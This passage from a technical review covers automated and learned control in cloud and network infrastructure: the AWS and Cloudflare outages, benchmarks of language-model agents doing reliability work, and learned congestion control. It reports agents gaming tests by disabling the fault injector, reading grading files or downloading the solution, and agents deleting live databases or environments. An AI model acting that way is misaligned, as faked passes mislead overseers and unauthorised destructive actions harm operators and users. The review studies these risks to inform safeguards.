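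Other automation removed machines that AWS could not yet replace. When health checks failed, it shut down virtual servers used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, while AWS was still having trouble launching new ones. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and some customers could not run queries while they waited for replacements. AWS restored service to the last of these customers at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair.

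| Stage | Feedback loop | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Empty DNS record | None, but every automatic repair failed | Stopped the automation and replaced the record |
| Expired leases | Timed-out attempts created more attempts | Throttled new work and restarted selected machines |
| Late network settings | None reported, only a backlog | Reduced the load on Network Manager |
| Failing health checks | Alternating results overloaded the checking system | Switched off automatic failover |

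The last loop is less certain than the one in the lease system. AWS says that alternating results slowed the checks and that slow checks caused failover, but it does not say whether slow checks also produced more alternating results.

### Limits on automatic action

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide while it fixed the race. Existing DNS records stayed in place, so DynamoDB kept working, although the automation could not add capacity. Howard said the system was running again in every region by 28 October. AWS also announced four longer-term changes:

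- extra protection against applying an incorrect DNS plan
- a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover
- tests of how the lease system recovers
- throttling of the systems that distribute network settings, based on the length of the queue

In the lease example, a queue limited to 500 attempts would never hold more work than the system could finish in time. In the three-zone example, a limit of one zone would have kept the application running at 90 per cent. But if two zones really had failed, the application would have kept sending half its traffic to a failed zone under the same limit.

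Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) notes that velocity control adds more automation. It argues that each such addition prevents a familiar kind of failure but can create rarer and more severe ones. It therefore recommends that companies match their investment in automation with investment in manual switches, like the one engineers used at 9:36, and in people who know when to use them.

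Howard said AWS is also considering sending routine DNS changes through a slow path and keeping a fast one for emergencies. Most DNS plans came from routine changes that could safely take hours, and with fewer plans the race would never have surfaced. But engineers would seldom use the fast path, so a fault in it could go unnoticed until an emergency.

### Cloudflare's bot detector

Four weeks later, automation spread a different fault around the world in seconds. Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Its bot detector uses machine learning to score how likely each request is to have come from a program instead of a person. The detector reads a "feature file" that lists the traits the model uses (Cloudflare, 2025). A database query produced a new file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network so that the detector could keep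 up with attackers.

On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Websites began returning errors at about 11:20.

Because the permissions change was reaching the database gradually, each new file could be good or bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had restored an old one worldwide by 14:30. Retries and a backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard until engineers added capacity at about 15:30.

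An older version of Cloudflare's software did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots also blocked real visitors. These scores came from the faulty file, not from anything the model had learned.

The AWS failure passed from one system to the next over several hours. At Cloudflare, most of the damage came from sending the same bad file to every machine, much as copied electrical designs made Virginia's data centres disconnect together. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) found that the company released new software in stages and automatically reversed it if something went wrong, but sent configuration files everywhere at once. A second change sent this way caused another outage on 5 December.

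Cloudflare (2026) reports that by May 2026 most internal configuration changes also went out gradually. A machine that cannot read a new feature file now keeps the last good one, or lets traffic through if it has none. Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November fault to reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detects it.

A third incident, in February 2026, shows why speed matters. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task that Cloudflare had written to replace a risky manual process. The task was meant to withdraw only the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove, but a bug made it start withdrawing all 4,306 customer blocks. It had withdrawn about 1,100 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

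The damage from a runaway task is roughly

D = r·t,

where r is the number of harmful actions per minute and t is the time until somebody stops it. Here r was about 22. At two a minute, the same 50 minutes would have cost 100 blocks. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. A limit on the number of actions would not have saved DynamoDB, where a single deletion removed every address. That would have required a check on the content of the change, such as a rule against publishing an empty list.

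### What carries over to learned controllers

No learned controller made the decisions behind either outage, so the outages are not evidence that learned control makes cascades larger. They also do not show whether fixed automation makes cascades larger on balance, because AWS relies on its DNS automation to route around hardware faults every day and nobody has published a count of the failures it contained.

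Stale information would mislead a learned controller just as it did the Enactor. Like the Enactor, a runtime shield that simulates an action when the controller proposes it checks only once, and the system may change while the action waits behind others. The shield should repeat the check immediately before execution or discard any proposal older than a few seconds.

Testing a controller by itself would also miss faults like the DNS race. Howard said that engineers might run a unit test a million times without seeing the sequence of events that caused the failure. Several learned controllers that share equipment would need joint tests in which engineers deliberately delay some of them. The fallback controller needs the same scrutiny. AWS's repair tools failed because they depended on the Enactor. The AWS support website had a bypass for when an account system failed to respond, but that night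 the system responded with invalid data. The bypass therefore did not activate, and customers could not open support cases.

Limits on the rate and size of actions are easier to transfer because designers can write them in ordinary code outside the neural network, where they apply regardless of what the network computes.

The method AWS used to find and fix its fault works less well for a neural network, which has no written rules to compare with a formal model. Engineers could still model the locks, queues and clean-up tasks around the network, treating it as able to choose any action at any time. If no sequence of actions could delete the live record, the record would be protected regardless of what the network had learned.

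## Language-model agents in cloud operations

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads alerts, logs and settings, forms a diagnosis, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Unlike the controllers described so far, it does not choose from a list of actions written in advance. Companies sell such agents for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, and engineers also use coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for this work. These agents count as learned controllers, but they learned mostly from text and code, not from simulated failures of the system they control.

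An operator cannot approve in advance every command that a language-model agent might issue. Huawei's designers could simulate all of the roughly 67,000 arrangements of the contest grid, but an agent's commands are strings of text, and ten words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can form 10³⁰ strings. Even the small fraction that are valid commands are far too many to test. A command that is harmless on a test copy can also do serious damage on a live system. The operator can instead limit the agent's tools, check each command as the agent proposes it, or undo the damage afterwards.

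### Breaking a working system on purpose

Researchers test these agents by installing a real application, sending it simulated customer traffic, breaking something and letting the agent try to repair it. Most tests use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and restarts those that crash. *AIOpsLab* (2025) offered 48 such problems and judged repairs by the state of the whole system. The first agents tested on it repaired between 0 and 55 per cent of the faults. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved 11.4 per cent of its reliability scenarios.

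Newer models have beaten those scores, and the tests had flaws. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that agents could find the program that injected faults in both tests and switch it off. In 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, repeatedly restarting programs cleared the alert without fixing the defect.

SREGym tests agents on 90 problems involving real defects, such as a wrong network port, faulty code or failing disk sectors, and hides the tool that introduces them. A repair counts only if the defect is gone and the system is healthy again. The best agent repaired 78.5 per cent of the problems. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired 60.7 per cent, and 53.7 per cent when the researchers added minor, unrelated disturbances. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found.

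Some of the problems are metastable failures. In one, Clark and colleagues set a timeout of 50 milliseconds, allow 30 retries, send 3,000 requests a second and briefly overload the processors. If every request used all its retries, the servers would receive about 90,000 attempts a second. The agents usually found the retry settings, but none identified both those settings and the capacity shortage that interacted with them.

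A partial diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. In 29 to 40 per cent of their changes, Claude Code and Codex used a type of command that restarts applications. Restarting servers ended the overload at Twitter, but restarting a cache can empty it and overload the database behind it.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests only diagnosis, using saved logs. An agent that misses any cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were real causes. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 per cent in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was in first place with 56.2 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

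Recent models do better on *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 repair and installation tasks. Claude Fable 5 earned 89.2 per cent of the marks and completed 77.8 per cent of its attempts perfectly. Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5 per cent of checks that the repaired function worked, but only 80.9 per cent of checks that the repair would last, for example through a restart. If a repair doesn't last, the fault can return during the next disturbance, when the system has less capacity to spare.

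Gao and colleagues also found that some agents took destructive shortcuts. One deleted live copies of a database's contents. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent at least once opened a damaged database before saving its log, which can destroy the information needed for recovery. Some agents inspected the grading files, and one downloaded the published solution. The researchers kept the affected scores and flagged no such behaviour by Fable 5.

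### Repairs that do harm

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, measured harm directly. They injected about 60 faults in an hour into each of three applications, so that about six were active at once, and called on the agent every two minutes. They also ran the same schedule of faults with no agent acting. Their measure of harm is

H = D_agent / D_none,

where D is the estimated number of requests that failed or were slow during the run. Above 100 per cent, the agent left users worse off than doing nothing would have.

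The table shows some of the 19 combinations tested. Runbook follows a written table of rules and uses no language model. ReAct lets the model choose each step. RAG gives the model a selection of logs and carries out the single plan the model returns. Keep-agent does the same, but written rules first group most of the alerts into incidents.

| Method | Model | Causes located | Faults repaired | Harm to users (H) | Actions outside affected services |
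|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | None | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 2.8% |
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 1.4% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 39.8% | 0% | 151% | 1.5% |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 132% | 17.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86% | 10.4% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.5% | 0% | 101% | 34.9% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0% | 0% | 81% | 0% |

Seven of the 19 combinations did worse than taking no action. RAG with Kimi K2.5 increased the harm by half, although nearly all its actions stayed within the affected services. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by written rules, reduced the harm with the same model and the same kind of plan, so the grouping may explain the difference. Small differences may be due to chance, since another agent, ORBIT, apparently changed nothing in the system, yet its results were 93 and 99 per cent.

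No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults before the test removed them after 4 to 12 minutes. The test was deliberately harsh and, with a budget of under $8 per run, did not use the strongest models. When a run had only five faults, ReAct handled 16.7 per cent from detection to repair, compared with none in the full test using the same model.

Each fault starts in one service and can spread to others that depend on it, so H includes some cascade effects. H does not separate the spread of the original fault from failures that the agent caused. The injected faults follow a fixed schedule, so an agent's mistake cannot make the next injected fault more likely.

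*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) comes closer to testing a cascade that the agent itself causes, though in general office and software tasks. It tests whether agents damage correct work when they are falsely accused of mistakes. One category, "cascading remediation", covers cases where one wrong correction leads to others. In one task, the agent is blamed for a double booking in misleading notes, and the harmful response is to delete a valid reminder and then publish a false cancellation. A false alert could start a similar sequence in a cloud system.

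### The Kiro incident

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper said the agent's decision to delete and rebuild the environment caused a 13-hour outage.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident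 in December* cites employees who said that AI tools received the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

In both accounts, an engineer was using Kiro, one service failed in one region, and the safeguards on access were too weak. The accounts differ on the cause, the seriousness, and whether a second incident affected AWS. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* reports that Amazon called the claim of a second incident "entirely false".

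The permissions made the deletion possible, but if the newspaper is right, it happened because the agent decided to do it. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but a conventional tool would have done so only if somebody had programmed or told it to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle this, Amazon would have to compare error rates for people and agents doing similar work with the same permissions.

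Neither account describes a cascade, because the failure stayed within one service. The October 2025 outage, which began with fixed automation, spread much further.

### Later reports of damage

*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Amazon issued a second rebuttal on 11 March 2026, about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have "broader impact than it should have". Whether a person or an AI tool made the error, the systems again failed to contain it.

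Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A person watching would have had almost no chance to intervene.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count of failures can't give a failure rate without a count of successful tasks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, concludes that they "rarely fail safely". It links 48 incidents to financial loss, mostly because agents rented more computing capacity than they needed.

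### Permissions, approval and undo

The strictest limit is read-only access, which lets an agent diagnose a fault but not change anything. An agent can still do a lot with this access. In SREGym, 60 to 72 per cent of the agents' tool calls were read-only commands, and agents typically ran 19 to 28 of these before making their first change.

Operators can also require approval for changes, as Kiro does by default. Approval protects against a bad command only if the approver has time to understand it. The Decoder reports that AWS made review by a second person mandatory after the incidents.

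SRE-Marathon divides its tools into tiers. Agents can read freely and restart programs, but for most other changes they must name an incident they have already reported. A separate program checks the target of each change and limits how many the agent can make at a time. Agents are forbidden to delete the whole test environment or read secrets. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, yet several still left users worse off. Agents can therefore do a lot of harm with ordinary commands even when the most dangerous ones are banned.

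The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes dividing permitted actions into low-risk and high-risk, and warns of the "wrong change at the wrong time". Such a division is difficult because an action's risk depends on when it is taken. Restarting one of ten servers is safe when all ten run at half capacity, but at 95 per cent it leaves the other nine with more work than they can handle.

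Staged rollout applies a change to a few machines first and continues only if they stay healthy. Cloudflare adopted it for configuration files after its outages. It works well for changes to many similar machines but cannot protect a single shared database.

Automatic undo lets an agent reverse a failed repair and try another. Clark and colleagues credit this feature for Stratus's 78.5 per cent repair rate, the best in their test. Undo can restore an old setting, but it cannot recover deleted data without a backup or stop a retry storm that the bad setting has already started.

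A runtime shield can catch some of an agent's errors before they take effect. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Ma, 2026) describes a shield that simulates each proposed repair, carries out only low-risk ones automatically and sends high-risk ones to a person. This reduced collateral damage from 25.6 to 5.2 per cent and added about eight seconds to the average recovery time. The result depends on what the simulator includes. If it leaves out customers' retries, for example, the shield could approve a restart that sets off an overload.

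### Faster repair against faster damage

Faster repair can limit a cascade. During the AWS outage, server leases kept expiring while the database was unreachable, so an earlier repair would have left a smaller backlog. Engineers took 50 minutes to find that the DNS records were wrong. In SREGym, the agents' average time to repair a fault ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, with timed-out runs counted as 30 minutes. SREGym used smaller systems and prepared faults, so the comparison is only suggestive. A provider could show the real effect by publishing how often similar outages occur, and how long they last, with and without agents.

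An agent that needs a hosted language model may also be unavailable during the outages that matter most. The Financial Times lists ChatGPT among the services that the October 2025 outage took offline.

Faster repair pays off on average if

q·E < S,

where q is the chance that the agent causes further damage, E is the extra outage that results and S is the time it saves. Suppose an agent repairs a service in 12 minutes instead of an hour, saving 48 minutes, while a harmful action adds 13 hours, or 780 minutes. The agent then has to cause such harm in fewer than about 6 per cent of incidents. If all the collateral damage in Ma's experiment were that severe, the agent would fail this test without the shield and only just pass with it.

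Rare errors that spread can outweigh the downtime the agent saves. If one incident in 1,000 led the agent to take down 100 services for 13 hours, it would add an average of 78 service-minutes of downtime per incident, more than the 48 it saves. A test of 90 incidents would miss such an error about nine times in ten. If permissions confined each action to a single service, the same error rate would add less than one service-minute per incident.

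## Learned congestion control and traffic routing on the internet

In October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Jacobson (1988) describes this in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* as the first of a series of "congestion collapses". Computers sent a packet of data again if its acknowledgement did not arrive in time. As queues grew, acknowledgements came later, so computers sent second copies of packets that were still on their way. The copies made the queues longer, much as retries sustain a metastable failure in a cloud service.

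### Slowing down when packets go missing

Jacobson changed the senders' software and left the network alone. The new software estimated acknowledgement times better, waited longer before each further repeat and started new connections gently. It also adjusted each sender's window, the number of packets the sender may have in transit at once. Jacobson assumed that a lost packet nearly always means congestion, which gave two rules:

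- After a round trip without loss, add one packet to the window.
- After a loss, halve the window.

This rule is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. Two senders that follow it end up with nearly equal shares of a link. Suppose the link can hold 100 packets, and both senders lose packets whenever their windows add up to 100.

| Loss | Sender A's window | Sender B's window | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
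| First | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Second | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Third | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

After the first loss the windows fall to 40 and 10, and each then grows by 25 before the link is full again. Each loss halves the gap between the windows, and the gap stays the same as they grow by equal amounts. If they grew by the same percentage instead, A would always have four times B's share. *Analysis of the increase and decrease algorithms for congestion avoidance* (1989) shows that the rule leads to efficient and fair sharing from any starting point.

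Jacobson tested the new software on four simultaneous transfers over one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and the slowest transfer ran at a sixteenth the speed of the fastest. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the slowest transfer ran at more than half the speed of the fastest.

The internet still depends on senders to slow down when the network is congested. Cubic, the default method in Linux, increases its congestion window along a cubic curve and reduces it after a packet loss. A learned sender replaces or modifies this rule.

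### How a learned sender works

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) introduced an early example, Aurora, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Aurora divides time into short intervals and observes three quantities for each of the last ten: how fast the delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its action raises or lowers the sending rate by up to about 2.5 per cent. The reward is

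10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator with one sender and link speeds of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second (Mbps). In tests, it used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbps. On a link that dropped 1 per cent of packets at random, Cubic kept slowing down unnecessarily, while Aurora mostly filled the link.

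When the network is overloaded, Aurora needs about 28 intervals to halve its rate, whereas Jacobson's rule halves it after a single loss. Aurora's reward also has no term for other senders. A loss rate of 10 per cent lowers the reward by 200 points, as much as 20 packets a second of throughput raises it. Leaving aside the penalty for extra delay, a sender would therefore raise its score if it could take 100 packets a second from its neighbours by causing that much loss. Jay and colleagues warned that Aurora might treat ordinary senders unfairly, and that an agent trained alongside them might learn to cause losses just to make them back off.

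Orca (2020) keeps Cubic and adds a neural network that periodically corrects it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *C3*:

W = 2^(2a) × W_Cubic,

where W is the window that Orca uses, W_Cubic is the one Cubic proposes, and the network chooses a between −1 and 1. Orca can therefore set anything from a quarter of Cubic's window to four times it. Its reward is throughput, less a penalty for loss, divided by delay. Including Cubic does not guarantee Cubic's caution. If Cubic halves its window from 100 packets to 50, the network can raise it to 200.

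### When learned senders share a link

Problems with sharing network capacity appeared early. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports that two hosts training with Aurora's method never settled into a stable state. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added hand-written rules to Aurora's training to discourage it from continually raising its sending rate.

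The broadest comparison is *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, by Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), which analysed 6,270 data transfers on an emulated network. Besides Orca, it tested Sage, which learned from records of hand-written senders, and Astraea, whose designers trained several copies together and included fairness in the reward. BBRv3 is a hand-written method from Google that estimates the link's capacity. Results depended heavily on the size of the buffer, the memory where packets queue. In the table, a medium buffer can hold as much data as is in transit when the path is full but no packets are queued. A small buffer holds a fifth of that and a large one four times as much.

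| Sender | Two copies with equal round-trip times | Against one Cubic sender |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | With a medium buffer, one took over twice the other's share | Took nearly everything with a small buffer |
| Sage | Mostly fair, but erratic with a small buffer | Yielded most capacity with a medium or large buffer |
| Astraea | Fair up to 140 milliseconds, less so above 160 | Yielded more as the buffer grew |
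| BBRv3 | Fair except with a large buffer | Took most capacity with a small or medium buffer |

BBRv3, which is not learned, can also be unfair, but the learned senders were harder to predict. With a medium buffer, Orca dominated Cubic if it started first and shared fairly if it started second. With a small buffer and several Cubic senders, Orca got up to about 100 times as much data through as the average Cubic sender. Astraea got at least ten times as much through as that average, although it had been only mildly unfair when competing with just one Cubic sender.

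Astraea also failed to share bandwidth fairly outside its training range. When four copies shared a link with a round trip of 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept far more than its share. Together the copies still used the link well, so measuring total throughput would not have revealed the problem.

Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried to make Aurora fairer in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project that used a simple simulator. When Aurora shared a link with Cubic, it got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput. Yet Cubic's throughput was only about 24 per cent lower than when it ran alone, which suggests that Cubic would have left most of this link unused anyway. Raising Aurora's penalty for packet loss from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the ratio to 5.2 and the drop in Cubic's throughput to 12 per cent. Mbrice and Liu also tried penalising Aurora for exceeding its fair share. They had tuned this penalty against another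 Aurora, and it increased the ratio with Cubic to 13.

Mbrice and Liu measured fairness with Jain's index,

J = (Σx)² / (n·Σx²),

where x is each sender's throughput and n the number of senders. It is 1 for equal shares and 1/n if one sender takes everything. Two ordinary Auroras scored 0.90, although earlier work had reported less than 0.5. Mbrice and Liu suspect that random loss in training had made their version quicker to retreat. None of their modified versions scored as high against an ordinary Aurora, so a change that helps one kind of neighbour may not help another.

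Language models can also act as senders. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), three such senders shared a link. In one version, they repeatedly overshot and lost packets, but they converged to nearly equal shares of the link when the researchers gave the model more flexibility.

### Queues and sudden changes

Learned senders did better at keeping queues short in the tests by Mazilu and colleagues. Sage and Astraea kept delays low, while Cubic and BBRv3 let long queues build up. Orca had the longest delays of the three senders trained with RL. With a small buffer, Orca and Sage both had to resend many packets, and Sage had never trained with a buffer that small.

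Mazilu and colleagues tested sudden changes by altering the link's capacity and round-trip time every ten seconds. Cubic performed best, Astraea achieved less than half the possible throughput, and Sage did worst. Orca and Astraea estimate congestion by comparing the current delay with the lowest they have observed. If the lowest was 20 milliseconds and traffic moves to a path that takes 120, they treat the extra 100 as queueing delay and slow down. A cable cut that moves traffic to a longer route could have this effect even if the new route has spare capacity. This would not overload the network, but users would get slower service than necessary.

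Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion more favourable to learned senders in *CCLab*. They trained an adversary to hurt each sender as much as possible by varying a link's capacity within limits. Utilisation fell by 12 per cent for Orca and 7 per cent for Canopy, a learned sender based on Orca. It fell by 19 per cent for Cubic and 30 per cent for TCP LP, a hand-written method that yields to other traffic. The learned senders adjusted their windows more precisely when capacity changed. Training Orca on the adversary's patterns raised its utilisation under attack from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent.

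The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues kept the link's own delay at 10 milliseconds, which avoided the change that Orca and Astraea responded to wrongly. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation and queueing delay, not how much capacity a sender left for others.

### What a certificate covers

Canopy, which Yang and colleagues first called C3, began as an attempt to fix Orca's erratic behaviour. Random errors of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay could make Orca keep a small window on a nearly empty link. Even with accurate measurements, at times it repeatedly cut Cubic's proposed window from more than 100 packets to fewer than 50.

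Their method checks a property such as "if the queueing delay is high, do not increase the window". Instead of testing single measurements, a verifier takes a whole range of them and calculates a range that contains every possible output. A controller with a single layer illustrates this:

a = 0.3 − 0.8x + 0.3y,

where x and y are two delay measurements, each between 0.8 and 1. At the midpoint of both ranges, a is −0.15. Each measurement can differ from its midpoint by 0.1, so a can differ by at most 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.11. It therefore lies between −0.26 and −0.04, and Orca's formula gives a window between 70 and 95 per cent of Cubic's. This proves that the controller reduces Cubic's window for every pair of measurements in the range.

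A real neural network has several layers, and the calculated range tends to become wider than the true one. The verifier can therefore fail to certify a safe controller, but it never certifies one that breaks the property. During training, the reward falls as the calculated range extends further beyond the permitted one, which pushes the network towards behaviour that the verifier can certify. Canopy's slowest 5 per cent of packets spent up to 78 per cent less time in queues than Orca's, with similar utilisation.

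The certificate covers one sender's next window for a given range of measurements. It does not show that a thousand certified senders would share a link fairly, or that the link would recover from an overload. Jacobson's rule is simple enough that researchers can prove results about several senders together, at least in an idealised network. A similar proof for Canopy would have to include the link and the other senders. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) extends formal checks of Aurora to much heavier packet loss than in its training, but that training involved only one sender and one link.

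### Choosing paths across a wide-area network

Senders decide how fast to transmit, but the network's operator chooses the routes. Large cloud companies connect their data centres with wide-area networks, usually under a central controller. It collects data on the demand between each pair of sites, runs an optimisation to split the traffic among several prepared paths, and configures the routers to match. A common aim is to minimise the share of capacity in use on the fullest link. Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues point out in *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* that such controllers can take minutes to react to a failure.

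Learned methods move most of the computation into training. DOTE, the method in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023), computes the traffic split directly from recent demands, without first forecasting the next ones. *Teal* (2022) represents the links and paths with a graph neural network trained by reinforcement learning, then corrects the result with a few steps of conventional optimisation. *RedTE* (2024) distributes the decisions among the routers so that they can respond to a burst of traffic in less than a second.

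*FIGRET* (2024) describes a learned method that computes its answer 35 to 1,800 times faster than the one Google used in its Jupiter data-centre networks, and lowers the average load on the fullest link by 9 to 34 per cent. Its training emphasises bursts of traffic. On networks with highly variable traffic, it had 41 to 53.9 per cent fewer episodes of serious congestion than DOTE. Ghavidel and colleagues gain speed without machine learning, by dividing a conventional optimisation among the network's switches, and get near-optimal results within seconds.

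### When links fail

When a path fails under DOTE, routers spread its traffic over the surviving paths in proportion to their existing shares, and DOTE does not recompute the split. If three paths carry 50, 30 and 20 gigabits a second and the first fails, the other two carry 60 and 40. If the second path can carry only 50, it is overloaded, even if the third could have taken the extra 10.

In tests with several random failures, DOTE did better than a method that forecast demand, even though that method knew in advance which links would fail. DOTE's designers conclude that forecasting errors did more damage than the failures. *Geminet* (2025) reports that two learned methods that recompute the split for the damaged network, Geminet and HARP, both did better than DOTE. Teal also recomputes without retraining. After large failures, it carried substantially more traffic than conventional optimisers,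 because traffic followed the old plan while they were still calculating.

An overloaded internet link drops packets rather than tripping like a power line, and the overload ends if the senders slow down. Whether a failure spreads therefore depends on routing and congestion control together, but researchers have mostly tested them separately. A fast routing controller might move traffic between short and long paths several times in a minute, and each move would change the delay that Orca and Astraea use to judge congestion.

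### Searching for the worst case

Random failures rarely include the worst one. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that searches for it. For a set of demands I, MetaOpt maximises

OPT(I) − H(I),

where OPT is the traffic that the best possible routing would carry and H is what a heuristic, a faster approximate method, carries.

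One heuristic, demand pinning, sends small demands along their shortest paths and optimises only the rest. For example, the links from A to B and from B to C might each carry up to 10 gigabits a second, with a demand of 10 from A to B and another of 10 from B to C. A small demand of 4 from A to C could take a longer, empty route, but the heuristic pins it to the shorter path through B. That leaves room for only 6 of each larger demand, so the network carries 16 gigabits a second in total, while the best routing would carry 24.

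The MetaOpt study used the patterns in such cases to improve the heuristics. However, for a heuristic that makes random choices, a search based on only a few samples of those choices found demands that were bad for those samples but not in general.

*Raha* applies the same idea to failures on Microsoft's production network. It searches for the probable combinations of failures and traffic changes that reduce performance most. It found degradations twice as large as those that tools limited to two failures could find. Microsoft uses the results to propose where to add capacity. A network that passes an N-1 check, or even a check of every pair of failures, may therefore still have serious weaknesses.

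MetaOpt and Raha examined conventional routing methods. Operators could use the same kind of search on a learned routing method, as Chen and colleagues did for senders. The search would need to cover failures as well as demands, because DOTE's rule for failed paths is separate from its training.

### What runs in production

The clearest production evidence for a learned method comes from Microsoft. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL-trained program that estimates the available capacity during Teams calls and so sets how much audio and video data to send. Microsoft trained it on about a million records of real calls, with a reward based on predicted sound and picture quality. In a live comparison with the previous hand-written estimator, the share of calls that users rated as poor fell by 11.41 per cent. The reward does not measure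 the effect on other traffic sharing the link.

Ghavidel and colleagues report that most deployed routing controllers still use optimisation or heuristics. One example is MegaTE, which Tencent has used in its cloud network since December 2022 (Miao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It relies on optimisation rather than a learned policy, and it reduced delays for real-time applications by up to 51 per cent.

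The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, asks designers to consider the risk of congestion collapse. Its guidelines, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, call for a sender either to stop when losses pass some threshold or to slow to one packet per round trip and then wait exponentially longer between packets. Designers must also assess whether a new method could starve others. But companies need no approval to deploy a new method. Cubic and BBR were both in wide use before the IETF had published a specification, and the first version of BBR caused sustained packet loss when several of its senders shared a small buffer.

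None of these studies measures whether learned senders make a collapse more or less likely. They come closest by measuring repeated packets, neighbouring senders left with too little capacity, and episodes of congestion. A laboratory could test for collapse by letting hundreds of learned senders share a link, cutting its capacity for a minute, restoring it, and recording how much data arrives afterwards, excluding repeats. In Jacobson's test of the old software, the senders kept the link full, but only 75 per cent of its capacity carried useful data.

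## Automated control in mobile networks and the Rogers outage

Senders can relieve a congested link by slowing down, but this does not help once a network's core routers have crashed. On 8 July 2022, the core routers crashed at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies. More than 12 million customers lost mobile and fixed service, and many could not reach the emergency number, 9-1-1. The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC.

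### One deleted filter

Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. The core routes traffic within the company's network and to the rest of the internet. According to MobileSyrup, which reported on the company's filing, the work began in February and the first five phases passed without incident. The sixth began at 2:27 a.m. on 8 July. At 4:43 a.m. staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which feed traffic into the core. Rogers called this a coding error, but Xona Partners says staff deleted the filter deliberately to tidy up the routers' configuration files.

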